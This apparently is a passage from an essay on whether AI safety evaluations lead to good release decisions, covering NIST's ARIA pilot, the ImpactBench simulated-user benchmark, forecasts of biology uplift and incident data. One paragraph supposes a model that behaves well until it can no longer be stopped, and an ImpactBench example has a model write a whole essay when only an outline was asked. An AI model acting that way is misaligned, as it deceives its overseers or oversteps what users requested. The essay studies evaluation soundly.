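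NIST has tried field testing in its ARIA programme. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Testers gave the applications fixed prompts, attacked them, and used them as ordinary people might. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. For instance, an application that had to avoid spoiling television plots stood in for systems that must protect private or dangerous information.

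The testing method could change the result a great deal. In example scores from NIST (2025), where 10 is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field test, while the television application rose from 2.29 to 4.29. The field scores include users' opinions, which fixed prompts can't provide, but counting only the judgements of NIST's annotators gives changes in the same directions. These are just two applications, and NIST warns against comparing them with each other, but they are a reason not to assume that fixed prompts always make a system look safer than it is.

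The pilot did not study the consequences of using a test. NIST defined validity in the pilot as how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use, so the term describes the application rather than the evaluation. The pilot's questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which records their intention, not what they ate. The programme continues, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

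Developers can also learn from a release by giving access to one group of customers at a time, in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group. This works for common effects on ordinary users, such as time saved or bad advice followed, but poorly for crime, particularly if the developer starts with customers it has vetted. The comparison measures the effect of the model, but to measure the effect of a test, the developer would have to let the score determine the next stage for some releases and not for others.

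Monitoring after release covers more people for longer. It can show whether models with low compliance rates really do less harm, as long as the developer allows for changes in who uses them and what other tools exist. Incident reports are better for learning how harm happens than how often it happens. A hundred reports about one model and ten about another may mean that the first is more dangerous, more popular or more closely watched. Some victims don't report harm because they don't notice it, as with the intrusions during Anthropic's tests.

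### Simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used a language model in place of human users. It tested ten models on 809 metrics of potentially helpful or harmful behaviour, such as encouraging healthy coping or discouraging contact with friends. In each of 48,540 conversations, one model played a teenager or an adult for six turns and another model judged the result. The tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that.

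The second figure, 46.9%, comes from scenarios that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed as stress tests. They warn against reading failure rates as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If such situations arose in 1 of every 200 real conversations, and models behaved harmfully only in them and at the same rate, about 0.2% of conversations would involve harmful behaviour. The metrics also measure behaviour, not its effects, so a model that passes a metric for supporting independence may not make anyone more independent.

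ImpactBench would nevertheless be a good choice for studying the consequences of an evaluation, because its public website is meant to help people choose a model. The website summarises results in an "AI nutrition label" with letter grades. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. Researchers could show the label to 1,000 parents who are choosing a chatbot for a teenager, withhold it from another 1,000, and follow both groups for a year. They might find that the label leads to better choices, or that parents put too much weight on a difference of 0.02.

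### Writing down the expected effects first

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that an organisation define what matters in its own setting before it chooses a test. It would consult managers, users and the people affected, then write a "Context Brief" that lists the decisions to make, the outcomes people care about, the ways the system might cause them, and the evidence needed for each. The brief also separates questions the organisation can answer from the system's outputs alone from those that require watching the system in use.

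Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank job applicants. Staff might want to know whether the tool saves time or creates more work, and whether it shifts liability onto them. The software might influence hiring because busy recruiters look mainly at the first few names. An accuracy score wouldn't show this. Without the brief, an evaluator might blame the model for a result that came from the recruiters' workload.

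The example illustrates a method but doesn't show that organisations using it make better decisions. Still, a brief of this kind would make a consequential study easier, because researchers would know which outcomes to record before anyone acted on a score. The railway could also state how it would choose between products without the evaluation, which would give it something to compare the results with.

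Forecasts can do the same for rarer events. In a companion to the biology trial, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted that 27% of the novices with models and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the forecasters underestimated the difficulty of the work and overestimated the benefit of having a model. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary, the results surprised many experts. Because the experts had recorded their predictions, they couldn't easily claim afterwards to have expected the results.

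A developer could record its estimate of the probability of a serious incident within six months if it releases a model as it is, and its estimate if it adds a filter first. Only one of these forecasts can be tested, because the developer will take only one of the options. Even if its tested forecasts proved accurate over many decisions, this would be little evidence about the options it rejected. When two options seem equally good, the developer could choose between them at random, which over many decisions would give it some results for both.

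### Harm that nobody can wait for

A defender of the procedural view might object that this evidence comes too late for the gravest risks. Nobody should wait for an epidemic to find out whether a biological weapons evaluation was valid. Even a smaller disaster would happen after the developer had relied on the score and released the model.

Messick asked about potential consequences as well as actual ones, so evaluators can study consequences before they occur. But predictions of consequences also need evidence. One source is near misses, in which some but not all of the steps towards a disaster occur. The biology trial shows why counting steps is useful and how it can mislead. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. Counting only finished sequences had concealed this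 progress. Yet people with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks, so using early progress to predict final success would have overestimated the danger.

Forecasts can link partial evidence of this kind to the likelihood of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and each other's answers. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and the same source reports how well such people had predicted the completed trial. A developer could still use the estimate to decide in advance how to respond to a fivefold uplift.

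How well these replies work depends on the risk. Wrongful refusals, bad medical advice and ordinary fraud are common enough that developers can count the harm within months, so they don't need substitutes. For cyberattacks, near misses are informative because many attacks leave records and stop short of disaster, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. For biological weapons, researchers can study separate steps with safer materials, but they have to guess how the steps combine and how many people would try.

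The replies are weakest for a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Such a model might produce no near misses, and forecasters would have no similar events to learn from. A decision about it has to be based on tests of what it can do and on how much harm a mistake would do.

This doesn't favour Cizek's definition of validity over Messick's. Under either, the developer has to justify the release, and it lacks the same evidence.

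### Attribution, access and disagreement

Even common harms have many causes. Suppose serious incidents at one developer fall from 10 to 6 per million conversations after it adopts the 3% rule. At a similar developer without the rule, they fall from 9 to 7 over the same period. Comparing the two changes suggests that the rule accounts for a fall of 2 and the other 2 would have happened anyway. The estimate is wrong if the first developer also hired more safety staff that year. Random assignment avoids this problem and makes sense where there are many hospitals, schools or customers to assign. Researchers may never get more than a plausible estimate for a rule that only a handful of companies apply.

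The developers also hold most of the data. An outsider can count published incidents but can't see how many conversations took place, which models the developer held back, or what the developer would have done without the test. Outside researchers could work with the developer's records under confidentiality rules, as accountants do, without publishing customers' conversations or successful attacks. Access would help most in studying fraud, bad advice and wrongful refusals, which leave traces in the developer's logs. It would help less once people can download a model and run it privately, because the developer has no logs of that use.

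Disagreement about harm is harder to resolve with data. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked outside experts to review some of ImpactBench's conversations. On four metrics that several experts judged, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn or doing the work for them. In 111 of the 741 judgements that NIST calls non-calibrated, annotators in the ARIA pilot couldn't tell whether an application had broken a rule, even though the pilot's rules were modest.

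Clearer definitions would reduce some of the disagreement about what counts as harm, but some of it comes from a difference in values. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asks Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, but the model writes the whole essay. The benchmark treats this as harm to the student's learning. A student who needs to pass the course might call it help, and a teacher might call it cheating. Holmes and colleagues would have the people affected say what matters before anyone measures it, which would at least make the choice of what to measure explicit. A study can then report grades, skills and satisfaction separately and let readers weigh them. People who disagree about the essay may still agree that deaths and stolen money are harms, so studies of those outcomes can go ahead without resolving the disagreement.
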